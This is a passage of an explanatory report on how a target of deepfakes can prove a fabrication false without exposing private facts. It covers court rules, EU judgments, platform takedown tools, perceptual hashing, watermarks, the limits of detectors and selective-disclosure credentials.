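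Under section 66B, the target doesn't have to prove that the picture is fake, so a conviction doesn't show that it is. A conviction establishes that someone shared the picture without consent, which would be equally true if the picture were real. An employer who wondered before the trial whether it was real could still wonder afterwards. This matters little to a target who mainly wants the sharing to stop or the sharer punished. Ana, however, wants people to know that she took no bribe, so she needs a finding about what happened.

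### Fabricated evidence in court

Ana may also face the hotel video as evidence against her, for instance if she sues the council for dismissing her and its lawyers want to show it to the jury. In American federal courts, the side that offers a recording must first authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what that side says it is. The video meets this standard if a reasonable jury could find that it is real, even if the judge is not convinced.

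To get the video admitted, it might be enough for a council manager who knows Ana to testify that the woman in it looks and sounds like her, and for someone who knows the hotel to identify the room. The jury can still reject the video, and the council still has to prove its case, but once jurors have seen what appears to be Ana taking an envelope of cash, she has a strong practical reason to explain where she was. The same low threshold helped the woman in the Iowa case, *State v. Amyda*, get a genuine recording admitted. A stricter rule would have protected Ana, but it would also have made that recording harder to admit.

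Since 2017, Rule 902 has allowed a qualified person to certify that a digital copy matches the original, typically because the two files have the same hash. No witness then has to come to court to authenticate the copy. For the hotel video, this would establish that the jury is watching an exact copy of the blogger's file, but it wouldn't show that the file is fake.

The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence rules has drafted Rule 901(c) to address deepfakes. Someone who claims that an item is an AI fabrication would first have to offer enough evidence to support that finding. The side offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A guilty person could not shift the burden merely by calling a genuine recording a deepfake.

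How much Ana must reveal depends largely on what satisfies the first step. She could offer a forensic report on the video, which would reveal nothing about her, or the appointment record, which would reveal the clinic. The draft does not specify which a judge should prefer. If experts could find no flaw in the video, her private alibi might be the only evidence that could shift the burden. Sometimes a video's flaws are obvious enough to expose it. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing case, Judge Victoria Kolakowski concluded that a supposed video of a witness was a deepfake and threw the case out. As generators improve, targets can rely less on such flaws.

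Proposed Rule 707, by contrast, covers output that everyone agrees came from a machine, when a party offers it without an expert witness. The judge would apply the tests that Rule 702 sets for experts, which include sufficient data and a reliable method reliably applied. The rule would not keep out the hotel video, because the council presents it as an ordinary recording, but it could keep out Ana's reply. If she ran the video through a detection tool and submitted a printout of the result, "94% likely AI-generated", she would have to show that the tool is reliable. That is a sensible requirement given how often such tools have disagreed.

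Neither rule was in force in early December 2026. The committee decided in 2025 to hold Rule 901(c) in reserve rather than publish it for comment. It published Rule 707, and the comment period closed on 16 February 2026. Two other judicial bodies must approve new rules before the Supreme Court sends them to Congress, which it must do by 1 May of the year they take effect. The earliest realistic date for Rule 707 is therefore 1 December 2027. Until then, a federal judge who suspects a deepfake can use the existing Rule 901 and the general power under Rule 403 to exclude evidence whose potential for unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

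### Data protection in the European Union

European data-protection law gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in some circumstances, erased. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice limit what evidence others may demand from a person who uses these rights.

*TU and RE v Google* (C-460/20, 2022) began with articles on an American website that criticised the investment model of a group of companies. One article included photographs of TU, who had a leading role in the group, with a luxury car and a helicopter, and of his partner RE in a convertible. The couple said the articles contained false claims. Other publications had accused the website of publishing negative stories to blackmail companies. The couple asked Google to remove the articles and the thumbnails from search results for their names. Google refused, saying it could not tell whether the articles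 were accurate.

The Court held that the person making the request must show that the information, or a more than minor part of it, is "manifestly inaccurate". They have to provide only the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and they do not need to win a judgment against the publisher first. Google has no duty to investigate for itself. If the evidence is good enough, Google must remove the link from results for the person's name. If the inaccuracy is not obvious from that evidence, Google can refuse, and the person can go to a court or a data-protection authority.

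If Ana lives in the EU and the blogger's page appears when people search her name, she could use this procedure and send her evidence to a company rather than publish it. But "reasonable" in this judgment refers mainly to how hard the evidence is to find, and her appointment record is easy to find. The Court did not say whether someone may withhold evidence because it is private. Ana could argue that a forensic report or the hotel's own statement should be enough, and data protection's general principle of collecting no more than necessary would support her, but Google might reply that the inaccuracy is not obvious. Even if she succeeded, the page would stay online and people could still find it through other searches.

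*Deldits* (C-247/23, 2025) comes much closer to protecting private evidence. VP, an Iranian transgender man, received refugee status in Hungary in 2014. His application had relied on medical certificates from a psychiatrist and a gynaecologist, yet the asylum register listed him as female. When he asked for a correction in 2022, the authority refused because he had not proved he had undergone gender reassignment surgery.

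The Court ruled that the authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence but could not require proof of surgery. Hungary had imposed the requirement through administrative practice, whereas EU law requires legislation for a restriction of this kind. The Court also held that the requirement undermined the essence of the rights to respect for private life and to the integrity of the person, and that it was unnecessary because a medical certificate could be enough. VP could therefore rely on the stated conclusion of a doctor who had examined him, without showing the authority his body or altering it.

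The approach in *Deldits* is close to what a target of fabricated content needs. Someone qualified sees the private facts and vouches for one conclusion, and the person who needs the conclusion has to accept it without seeing the rest. But the register in *Deldits* was not a fabrication, and the judgment binds public bodies that keep records, not podcasters or their audiences. In an American lawsuit, the other side would normally be entitled to investigate the basis for the doctor's certificate, question the doctor and ask for its own examination.

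### Ways to limit who sees the evidence

Courts can limit who sees private evidence and how it is used, and defamation plaintiffs have relied on these limits for decades. Under a *protective order*, an American judge can require the side that receives a document to use it only for the case. A stricter order lets only the lawyers see it, so the blogger would never see the appointment record. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), a religious leader sued two newspapers for defamation, and the papers demanded the names of his group's members and donors. The trial judge ordered him to supply donor and membership information but barred the papers from publishing it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order, even though it restricted the press. England has a similar general rule that a party may use disclosed documents only for the proceedings until someone reads them out or refers to them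 at a public hearing.

As that exception suggests, the main weakness is that protection is strongest early in a case, while lawyers are exchanging documents, and weakest at trial, when Ana needs to use the evidence. American courts presume that the public may see what a judge relies on to decide a case. Ana would usually need to show compelling reasons to *seal* the appointment record at that stage (keep it out of the public file), and embarrassment alone is rarely enough. A medical record has a better chance of being sealed than most documents. But if she testifies in open court that she was at a clinic, journalists can report it, and sealing the record achieves little.

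A judge can also read a document privately, or *in camera*. Judges do this mostly to settle arguments about disclosure, such as whether a privilege covers a letter. Ana might ask the judge to look at her record, confirm that it places her 400 km from the hotel, and tell the blogger nothing more. That would be close to a zero-knowledge proof, with the judge's word in place of the mathematics. Courts will hardly ever decide the main issue this way, because the blogger has a right to challenge the evidence against him. He might want to ask whether the clinic recorded the time correctly, or whether the patient was really Ana. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that English judges have no power, without legislation, to try an ordinary damages claim on evidence that one side cannot see. The government had asked for such a procedure to protect intelligence secrets,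 so a court is unlikely to allow one to protect the details of a clinic visit.

Suing under a pseudonym hides the plaintiff's name but not the evidence. American courts allow it as an exception, after weighing the plaintiff's privacy against open proceedings and fairness to the defendant. Pseudonymity suits victims of intimate deepfakes, who want the images removed and gain nothing from publicity. In England, complainants in most sexual offence cases, including those under section 66B, automatically have anonymity for life.

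Suing under a pseudonym suits Ana badly. She wants to restore her reputation, and a judgment that "Jane Doe" took no bribe would do that only if she told people she was Jane Doe. They would then also know that the clinic visit described in the judgment was hers. American judges have been reluctant to allow pseudonyms in such cases. In *Doe v. Doe* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld a refusal to let a man sue anonymously for defamation over an accusation of sexual assault. Ana could keep the pseudonym and show the judgment privately to her employer, but the strangers who saw the video under her real name would not learn of it.

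## What platforms ask of people who want a fake removed

A lawsuit is slow and expensive, so many targets start by asking the website hosting the fake to remove it. A platform can remove the hotel video without deciding where Ana was on 3 March, so removal is far less intrusive than a trial. It also achieves less, because people who have already watched the video may never learn that it is gone, and those who notice may think Ana wanted it hidden because it was true.

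The amount of personal information a target has to hand over varies widely. YouTube searches for fakes of people who give it an identity document and a face scan, while software that examines the fake itself needs nothing from the target.

### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube's likeness detection works much like Content ID, the system that finds copyrighted music and film in uploaded videos, except that it looks for faces. To use it, Ana would have to be over 18 and own or manage a channel. According to YouTube, she would then go through these steps:

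1. She agrees to let YouTube use biometric technology to search for her.
2. She submits a government-issued identity document and a short selfie video. Checking them can take up to five days.
3. YouTube turns the selfie video, along with images of her face from her own uploads, into a *face template*, which is a numerical description of the face.
4. Software scans each newly uploaded video once, detects every face in it and compares those faces with the templates of enrolled people. YouTube says it immediately discards the data on faces that match nobody.
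5. Possible matches appear in a list. For each one, Ana can ask for removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright complaint if the video reuses her own footage, or leave it online.
6. If she asks for removal, the form fills in her full legal name, and the staff who review it may see a still from her selfie video.

A match means only that a face looks like Ana's. YouTube warns that the list may include genuine footage, which it will not remove under its privacy rules. It also considers whether a video is parody or satire. YouTube does not scan older videos (Rijo, *Likeness detection*, 2026), so if the blogger posted his video before Ana enrolled, the tool could find only later copies.

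Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a *likeness claim*, which can block a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on four grounds (Rijo, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, 2026): the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; it was not altered or made with AI; or the person does not appear in it.

If the blogger says nobody altered the hotel video, YouTube has to decide whether it is real. In its announcement, YouTube gave no timetable for these decisions and did not say whether a human makes all of them. Ana might feel she had to send in her appointment record to win, although her face and identity document were enough to file the claim. The uploader can also see who filed the claim and whose likeness the system detected. For someone who broadcasts under a pseudonym, that could be a worse disclosure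 than anything in the fake.

YouTube developed the tool with Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and athletes, and named its first creator testers in April 2025. Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) reported in September that YouTube was expanding the tool to everyone in the Partner Program, whose members earn money from their videos. Rijo dates the first wave of the rollout to 21 October. A pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists got access in March 2026, and entertainers followed in April. In May, YouTube announced that it would open the tool to all creators over 18, according to Biometric Update's *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes*. The tool remains experimental and is not available in every country.

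Detection of cloned voices is less advanced. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reported the addition of voice detection in September, while *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout) described it as coming later. On 4 December, YouTube began introducing a tool that finds AI imitations of artists' singing voices, according to *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026).

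Early users of YouTube's detection tool rarely asked for removal. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice-president, said most of what they found was "fairly benign or additive to their overall business", according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. He was describing creators with large audiences, some of whom may welcome the extra attention. Ana is worried about a single video and has no business that could benefit from it.

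### The dispute over face data

YouTube keeps the selfie video, legal name and face template for up to three years after the person last signs in. If someone signs in every week, her data could stay in the database indefinitely unless she turns the feature off or deletes her account. Information from her identity document stays in a separate Google payments profile until she deletes it there.

In December 2025 CNBC reported a dispute over whether Google could use data from YouTube's likeness detection to train AI. Experts pointed out that the enrolment process relied on Google's general privacy policy, which says that public content, including biometric information, can help train the company's models. YouTube replied that it had never used likeness data for this purpose. Its spokesperson Jack Malon said "our approach to that data is not changing", according to the CNBC text reproduced by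 the AI Incident Database. Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used* (2025) adds that YouTube had no plans to change the policy but was considering clearer wording inside the product.

The help page now describes a separate, optional checkbox that lets YouTube use face and voice templates to improve its detection models. People can withdraw this permission later. On the same page, YouTube promises not to use the enrolment data for Google's generative models "without your consent". YouTube's announcement of the March 2026 expansion, *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, says without that qualification that the data does not train those models.

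An enrolled person cannot check whether YouTube keeps either promise, though it would be odd to dismiss them without evidence that it had broken one. If her face template leaks, she cannot replace her face as she could a password. Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) reports a broader worry among privacy advocates that such tools make it normal to give biometric data to large technology companies. Cryptographers have proposed keeping a face template hidden and checking it with a zero-knowledge proof, but YouTube's process has no such step.

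Ana can ask YouTube to remove an AI fake without enrolling, by filing an ordinary privacy complaint. Tech.co's *YouTube Now Lets You Report AI-Generated Videos That Look Like You* explains that the person must be "uniquely identifiable" in the video and that the uploader gets 48 hours to respond. Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos* lists what YouTube then considers, including whether the video is synthetic, whether the uploader has disclosed that, whether it looks realistic, and whether it shows a public figure committing a crime. Ana doesn't have to give YouTube a face template this way, but she has to find and report every new copy herself.

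### Notices under the Take It Down Act

American law lets the target of a sexual image ask for its removal with very little evidence. Section 3 of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove an intimate image published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

The request must be in writing. Ana has to sign it, identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, and give contact details. She also has to state briefly that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, and include any information that would help the platform determine this. A lawyer or another authorised person can sign the request and act as the contact. Section 3 does not mention an identity document or a photograph for comparison.

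Ana also does not have to show that the image is fake. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces section 3, tells victims that they can have images removed whether the images are "real or fake" (FTC, 2026). This solves the worst problem with the undated nude, since nobody needs to compare it with her body. The drawback, as under England's section 66B, is that a successful request does not establish that the picture was fake.

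The law is less clear about how much a platform should check. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes two readings of "valid request". Under the first, a request is valid if it contains the required information, and the platform must remove the image. Under the second, the platform must also be satisfied that the image is intimate and was published without consent.

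Under the second reading, platforms could again demand private evidence. If an uploader says that Ana agreed to the picture, a cautious reviewer might ask for messages between them. The Act gives this reading some support because it protects platforms from liability for good-faith removals where unlawful publication is "apparent" from the facts. That wording suggests some assessment of the facts, but the Act doesn't specify how much.

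Platforms have a strong reason to remove reported images before checking them, because a violation can cost up to $53,088, while taking down a lawful image in good faith carries little risk. This helps genuine targets, but also people who misuse the process. Section 3 sets no penalty for a false request and gives the uploader no procedure for contesting one, so a politician could try to use it against embarrassing but lawful photographs.

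The Act's definition of a "digital forgery" covers only convincing fakes, but many of the images that Ding and Suresh studied carry labels saying they are fake. A platform might argue that a labeled image is not a digital forgery, and the target would then have to argue that the fake was convincing. The platform's argument looks weak because Section 3 never uses the term, but courts have not yet settled the point.

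Enforcement began on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) had written to 15 large companies the week before, including Meta, TikTok and X, and it opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests. It also warned 12 "nudify" sites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In its template for those warning letters, the FTC stated that it had made no formal determination that the recipient had broken the law.

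In June the Justice Department announced a criminal case over websites that allegedly published AI-generated intimate images, and seized their domain names. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by NCOSE, an American group that campaigned for the law, calls these the first domain seizures under the Act. People still waiting for a removal after 48 hours can use the complaints website given in the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

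The law doesn't cover the bribery video, which is not intimate. Even for the nude, platforms must look only for identical copies, so someone can crop the image and post it again. The FTC's guidance for businesses says people don't need an account to file a request, but they still have to contact each platform separately. Ding and Suresh object that takedown procedures place the work of removal on survivors, some of whom lack the money or emotional strength for it.

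### Matching a picture without sending it

StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets an adult alert several platforms at once, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Reddit, without uploading the picture. NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images. Children can use a separate American service called Take It Down, which has the same name as the Act.

Ana selects the nude on her phone, and software on the phone calculates its hash. Only the hash goes to StopNCII, which passes it to the participating companies. They compare it with the hashes of pictures on their own services. If a picture's hash is close enough, the company checks whether the picture breaks its rules and, if so, removes it. Ana doesn't have to give her name or say whether the picture is real.

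StopNCII uses a *perceptual hash*, which describes roughly how a picture looks. An ordinary hash such as SHA-256 would be nearly useless for matching copies, because it changes completely when a picture is saved at a slightly lower quality. PDQ, a widely used perceptual hash that Meta developed, shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 grey pixels and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark in it. For each pattern it records 1 if the measurement is above the median and 0 if it is below, giving a 256-bit hash.

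A simplified version of image matching divides each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and writes 1 for the eight brightest squares and 0 for the rest. Two pictures match if their bits differ in no more than two positions.

| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from Ana's | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nude on Ana's phone | 1011 0010 1100 0110 | 0 | – |
| A compressed copy | 1011 0100 1100 0110 | 2 | Yes |
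| An unrelated picture | 0001 1110 0101 1010 | 8 | No |
| A mirror image of the nude | 1101 0100 0011 0110 | 8 | No |

The compressed copy's hash differs only in the second group, where 0010 has become 0100. The hashes of unrelated pictures differ in about half their bits, or about 8 out of 16 here and 128 out of 256 in PDQ. Meta recommends treating two PDQ hashes as a match if they differ in no more than 31 bits, or about 12%.

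An abuser can easily avoid a match by mirroring the picture. Anyone would recognise the mirror image as the same picture, but its hash is as far from the original's as the unrelated picture's is. A platform can solve this by also checking mirrored and rotated versions, whose hashes PDQ can calculate with little extra computation. Cropping is harder to handle because it moves everything in the frame. For video, StopNCII has used an exact hash called MD5, so re-saving a clip is enough to avoid a match. And if the abuser runs the same clothed photograph through a nudifying program again, the result is a new picture with its own hash.

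A looser threshold would catch more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. Simple images, such as a pale shape on a dark background, can have similar hashes by coincidence, and an attacker can build a harmless-looking picture that matches. People can also dishonestly submit the hash of an innocent picture, such as a rival's campaign photograph, and StopNCII cannot detect this because it never sees the picture. Platforms therefore have good reason to look at a matching picture before removing it, although their staff may then see the nude.

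A hash can reveal some of what an image shows. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Sophie Hawkes and three colleagues used generative AI to reconstruct approximate images from several kinds of perceptual hash, including PDQ. Because 256 bits are far too few to hold a photograph, the AI guesses the missing details, but the result could still show that the person in the picture is naked and roughly how she is posed. The researchers recommend cryptographic matching, which would let platforms compare hashes without seeing the victim's. The risk matters more for real intimate photographs, but Ana would not want strangers to have a blurry version of the fake either.

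She also needs a copy of the image to hash it, so someone who has only heard that a fake of her is circulating cannot use StopNCII until she finds it or a friend sends it to her. The FTC's guidance partly addresses this by encouraging platforms to share with StopNCII the hashes of images they remove. A successful notice to one company could then protect her on other platforms.

None of this works on sites that ignore the hash list. Ding and Suresh count more than 50 websites dedicated to sexual deepfakes, whose owners have little reason to take part. Private messages are another gap. The pornographic clip of Cara Hunter spread on WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so the company cannot read them or compare their pictures with a list.

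### Watermarks and generators' records

Evidence about how someone made a fake can help Ana without revealing anything about her. This evidence is easiest to find when the image generator marks its own output. Google's SynthID, for example, changes the pixels of an AI image in a pattern that people cannot see but Google's software can detect. The pattern is meant to survive compression and resizing. Since November 2025, anyone has been able to upload a picture to Google's Gemini app and ask whether it contains the SynthID pattern.

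A SynthID watermark in the hotel video would be good evidence that one of Google's AI tools was used, but it wouldn't establish whether the tool generated the video or edited it. Someone who sharpens a real photograph with AI can end up with a watermarked picture of a real event, and a guilty person could do this on purpose to discredit real evidence. Ana would therefore want to know which parts of the video AI had changed.

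A missing watermark doesn't prove that a video is real, because the forger might have used a generator that doesn't add one, edited the video by hand, or removed the mark. In 2025 researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that their program UnMarker had removed 79% of the SynthID marks they tested, a figure Google disputed. Detection can also miss an intact mark or give inconsistent results, as it did on the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in January 2026. If the blogger writes that "SynthID found nothing", he gives his readers almost no evidence about whether the video is real, although many of them will probably take it as a sign that it is.

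Some companies can also search their own records. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, it said it could trace videos back to Sora with internal image and audio search tools. Such a search might still work after someone has removed a watermark, because it compares the video's content with the generator's output. The company may also know which account made the video and what photograph the user uploaded, which would be far stronger evidence than a watermark alone.

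But Ana cannot search these records herself. She would have to guess which company to ask, then persuade it to look or get a court order. Keeping such records also reduces the privacy of everyone else who uses the generator, since the company has to retain what they made or at least a fingerprint of it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate images, video, sound or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing, or that do not substantially change what the user put in, are exempt. Providers may combine watermarks with other methods, including signed C2PA labels, which attach a record of origin to the file.

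Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to AIR Media-Tech's guide for video creators, *YouTube AI Policy 2026* (2026). An amendment gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Article 50 also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. This disclosure duty does not cover personal, non-professional use, so a classmate who makes fake nudes of a friend does not have to label them under the AI Act, though he may be breaking other laws.

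Marks also work only if platforms look for them. In a 2025 audit, *Indicator*, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 pieces of AI-generated content to several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

The hardest problem is *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own computer. The AI Act's marking duty applies to free, open-source generators too, but a user can remove the code that adds the mark. Stable Diffusion's original code, for an early open image generator, added an invisible watermark in a separate step after making the picture, and users could turn that off by deleting a line. Researchers have since built watermarks into the model itself, but someone with the weights can retrain the model to weaken them. No company keeps records of what people generate on their own computers.

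Sexual deepfakes depend heavily on nudifying programs. Ding and Suresh point out that American guidance on synthetic content mostly suits large commercial generators. For instance, it proposes blocking certain words in prompts, but a nudifying program needs only a photograph and has no prompt to filter. Ding and Suresh also cite a survey in which labelling pornographic deepfakes as fictional did not make people consider them less wrong.

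### Detectors and base rates

If a video has no mark, Ana can run it through a deepfake detector, which looks for traces that generators tend to leave, such as unnatural texture or lips that don't quite match the sound. The detector usually returns a score for how likely the video is to be fake. Researchers train detectors on known fakes, so a detector may miss traces left by newer generators.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published in 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024 on social media and among users of a detection service, including 45 hours of video and 1,975 images. Open-source detectors' AUC, a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake, was 50% lower for video and 45% lower for images than on older academic test sets. The best commercial video detector was right about 78% of the time, compared with the researchers' estimate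 of roughly 90% for human forensic analysts.

The reliability of a "fake" result also depends on how common fakes are among the videos checked. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 78% of fakes and 78% of genuine videos, and a platform runs it on 10,000 uploads, of which 100 are fake. It would flag 78 of the fakes and 22% of the 9,900 genuine videos, or 2,178, so about 97% of the flagged videos would be genuine. Even if the detector were right 99% of the time, it would flag 99 fakes and 99 genuine videos, so half its "fake" results would be wrong.

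In general, if a share *p* of the videos are fake, and the detector flags a share *d* of the fakes and a share *f* of the genuine videos, the proportion of "fake" results that are wrong is

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

This is why a platform cannot sensibly remove everything a detector flags. Flags are more reliable for reported videos, because fakes are much more common among them. If 500 of 1,000 reported videos are fake, the 78% detector flags 390 fakes and 110 genuine videos, so only 22% of its "fake" results are wrong. That may be good enough to send a video to a human reviewer, but not to settle whether Ana took a bribe.

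The same detector would label 110 of the 500 fakes genuine. That would leave those targets worse off, since the blogger could cite the result against them. Ana can ask for a check with a second detector, but detectors trained on similar fakes may make the same mistake, and if the two results differ, she still has no proof. The hotel video may lack a helpful background detail such as the dated screen in Netanyahu's café, and if a detector wrongly labels the video genuine, Ana's employer has one more reason to ask where she was.

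## Credentials that reveal one fact at a time

Some fabrications concern facts that an official body records. Suppose the blogger follows the hotel video with a forged letter from the licensing authority, telling Ana that it has withdrawn her driving licence for drunk driving. A photograph of the licence would help her rebut the letter, but would also show everyone her date of birth, her licence number and, in some countries, her home address. *Selective disclosure* lets her show some signed facts from a document and withhold the rest.

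The licensing authority is the *issuer* in such a system. It signs a digital credential and sends it to Ana, the *holder*, who keeps it in a wallet app on her phone. Anyone who checks what she shows, such as her employer, is a *verifier*.

### Salted hashes

An ordinary digital signature covers a whole document, so if Ana blacks out her address, the signature no longer matches. The usual solution is for the issuer to sign a list of hashes instead. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, set out an internet standard for this called SD-JWT. The ISO standard for mobile driving licences, published in 2021, uses the same idea with a different file format. The steps in SD-JWT are:

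1. For each fact, the issuer picks a long random value, called a *salt*, and joins it to the fact's name and value.
2. The issuer hashes each combination, shuffles the hashes and signs the list. The signature also covers details that stay visible, such as the issuer's name and the expiry date.
3. The issuer sends the holder the signed list, along with all the facts and their salts.
4. To reveal one fact, the holder sends the verifier the signed list, the fact and its salt.
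5. The verifier checks the signature, hashes the fact with its salt and looks for the result in the list.

Fett and colleagues give the example of John Doe, born on 1 January 1940. The salt for his birth date begins with Pc33JM2L. Hashing that salt together with the label "birthdate" and the date gives a value that begins with gbOsI4Ed. If John reveals the date and its salt, the verifier computes the same hash and finds it among the eight in the main list. If he changed the year to 1950, the hash would differ and the check would fail. The other seven hashes look like random characters, and the verifier cannot tell which one stands for his address.

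The salts stop a verifier from guessing the hidden facts, as the random number does in a commitment. A century has only about 36,500 dates, and without salts a laptop could hash them all in a fraction of a second. Fett and colleagues recommend at least 128 random bits of salt. A computer that tested a billion billion salts a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit salt with a single date. Each fact also needs its own salt. If all of John's facts shared one, he would reveal it along with his birth date, and the verifier could use it to test guesses at his phone number.

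The length of the list can also reveal private facts. If the authority added an entry only for drivers with a medical condition, their lists would be one hash longer than everyone else's. Issuers can prevent this by adding decoy hashes that don't correspond to any fact.

John can reveal only facts that the issuer wrote down in advance, so he cannot turn his birth date into "over 18" himself. Mobile driving licences therefore include separate yes-or-no entries for particular ages.

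The signed list is a file, so anyone who has a copy could present it as their own. To prevent this, the issuer can include a public key in the credential and store the matching secret key in Ana's phone. Each time Ana shows the credential, her phone signs a fresh random number from the verifier. A copied file is useless without the phone, though Ana could still lend the phone to someone.

None of these checks shows whether the authority withdrew the licence after signing it, which is what the forged letter claims. Ana's employer also needs to know the licence's current status. If the employer asks the authority about Ana, the authority learns that someone is checking her licence. It learns much less if it publishes one status list for many licences and verifiers download the whole list.

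### How a signature can identify its holder

Suppose Ana had joined an online forum for patients under a pseudonym, using her licence to show only that she was over 18. To disprove the letter, she now posts the same credential publicly, with her name and the licence's status. The forum's operator can see that the credential carries the same signature both times, and so can work out which member is Ana and that she is a patient.

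This problem is called *linkability*. Issuers can reduce it by giving Ana, say, 50 copies of her licence, each with its own salts, phone key and signature. If she uses each copy once, the forum and the public see different signatures. The issuer must also round or randomise the times in the credential, because two copies with the same unusual issue time would be easy to match.

Single-use copies require a lot of signing. If ten million drivers each used 50 a month, the authority would have to make six billion signatures a year. Bormann and Lehmann (2026), in *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets*, add that wallets have to create and manage all the matching keys, which is expensive if the keys are stored in secure hardware on a server.

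The copies also don't hide Ana from the authority, which made all 50 signatures and can keep a record of them. If the forum passes on the signature it saw, the authority can look up her name. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that no salted-hash system can prevent this. They warn that a government issuer may be able to make verifiers report what people show them.

### BBS signatures

An *anonymous credential* avoids linkability by having the wallet give a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid signature from the issuer, without ever showing the signature. BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, make these proofs simple and fast.

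In BBS, the issuer first writes the facts as numbers *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and combines them into a single value:

*B* = *g* · *h*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*<sub>1</sub></sup> · *h*<sub>2</sub><sup>*m*<sub>2</sub></sup> · …

Here *g* and the *h* values are public points on an elliptic curve. On such a curve, raising a point to a power is easy, but working out the power from the result is infeasible for existing computers. The issuer then uses its secret key *x* and a random number *e* to compute the signature:

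*A* = *B*<sup>1/(*x* + *e*)</sup>

For each showing, Ana's wallet picks a new random number *r* and sends two values:

*A*′ = *A*<sup>*r*</sup> and *Ā* = *B*<sup>*r*</sup> · (*A*′)<sup>−*e*</sup>

Since *A*<sup>*x* + *e*</sup> = *B*, the second value equals the first raised to the power *x*. The verifier can check this using the issuer's public key, without knowing *x*. The wallet also proves in zero knowledge that it built *Ā* from a list of facts that includes the ones Ana is revealing.

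The verifier never sees *A*, *e* or the hidden facts. The wallet uses a different *r* at the next showing, so both values change. Any credential from the same issuer could have produced either pair, so even the issuer cannot tell from the values whose credential it was. With additional mathematics, the wallet can also prove that a hidden birth date falls before a certain day, so the issuer needs no separate "over 18" entry.

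Ana still has to give her name when she answers the forged letter, because an anonymous person's valid licence wouldn't prove anything about her. But the forum can no longer use that public answer to identify her.

### Proofs over existing signatures

BBS is hard to adopt mainly because many governments sign credentials with machines that support only older algorithms, such as ECDSA, a widely used digital signature standard. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) reports from informal interviews that issuers seemed unwilling or unable to pay for replacements.

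If nobody can trace a credential, people can share it without getting caught. A man accused of fraud could borrow his brother's anonymous proof of a clean criminal record. To prevent this, issuers often tie credentials to a phone's *secure element*, a tamper-resistant chip that holds a secret key, but these chips don't support the arithmetic that BBS signatures need.

Frigo and shelat at Google designed a method that requires no changes to issuers or phones. The authority signs an ordinary mobile driving licence with ECDSA. Ana's phone then runs the checks a verifier would normally run, including those on the authority's signature, the hashes and the secure element's signature. It sends the verifier a zero-knowledge proof that all the checks passed and that the licence contains the fact she is revealing.

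Earlier systems of this kind were too slow for everyday use. One from 2016, based on a signature algorithm other than ECDSA, took between 61 and 160 seconds to present a credential. Most proof systems also have to imitate the arithmetic of ECDSA's standard curves in another number system, which takes 40 to 100 times as many operations. Frigo and shelat found an efficient way to do this arithmetic in its original number system. They prove the SHA-256 hashes in a separate number system that suits them better, and add a check that both parts of the proof use the same hidden data.

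Their system took 60 milliseconds to prove a single ECDSA signature and about 1.2 seconds to prove a full mobile licence on a phone. According to *Longfellow*, a technical summary named after the system, verification takes about 0.68 seconds on a Pixel 6 Pro and a proof is about 300 kB. The system needs no *trusted setup*, a procedure for creating shared parameters that all issuers and verifiers would have to trust. Mohnblatt explains that Google Wallet's age check uses Longfellow. The specification, Frigo and shelat's *Longfellow ZK* (2026), was still a draft in July.

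It is also possible to combine a BBS signature from the issuer with an ECDSA signature from the phone. Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026), in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*, give rough estimates for the options:

| Issuer's signature | Phone's signature | Proving time | Proof size | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBS | Schnorr or BLS, which suit such proofs | 10 ms | 1 kB | Issuers and phone chips |
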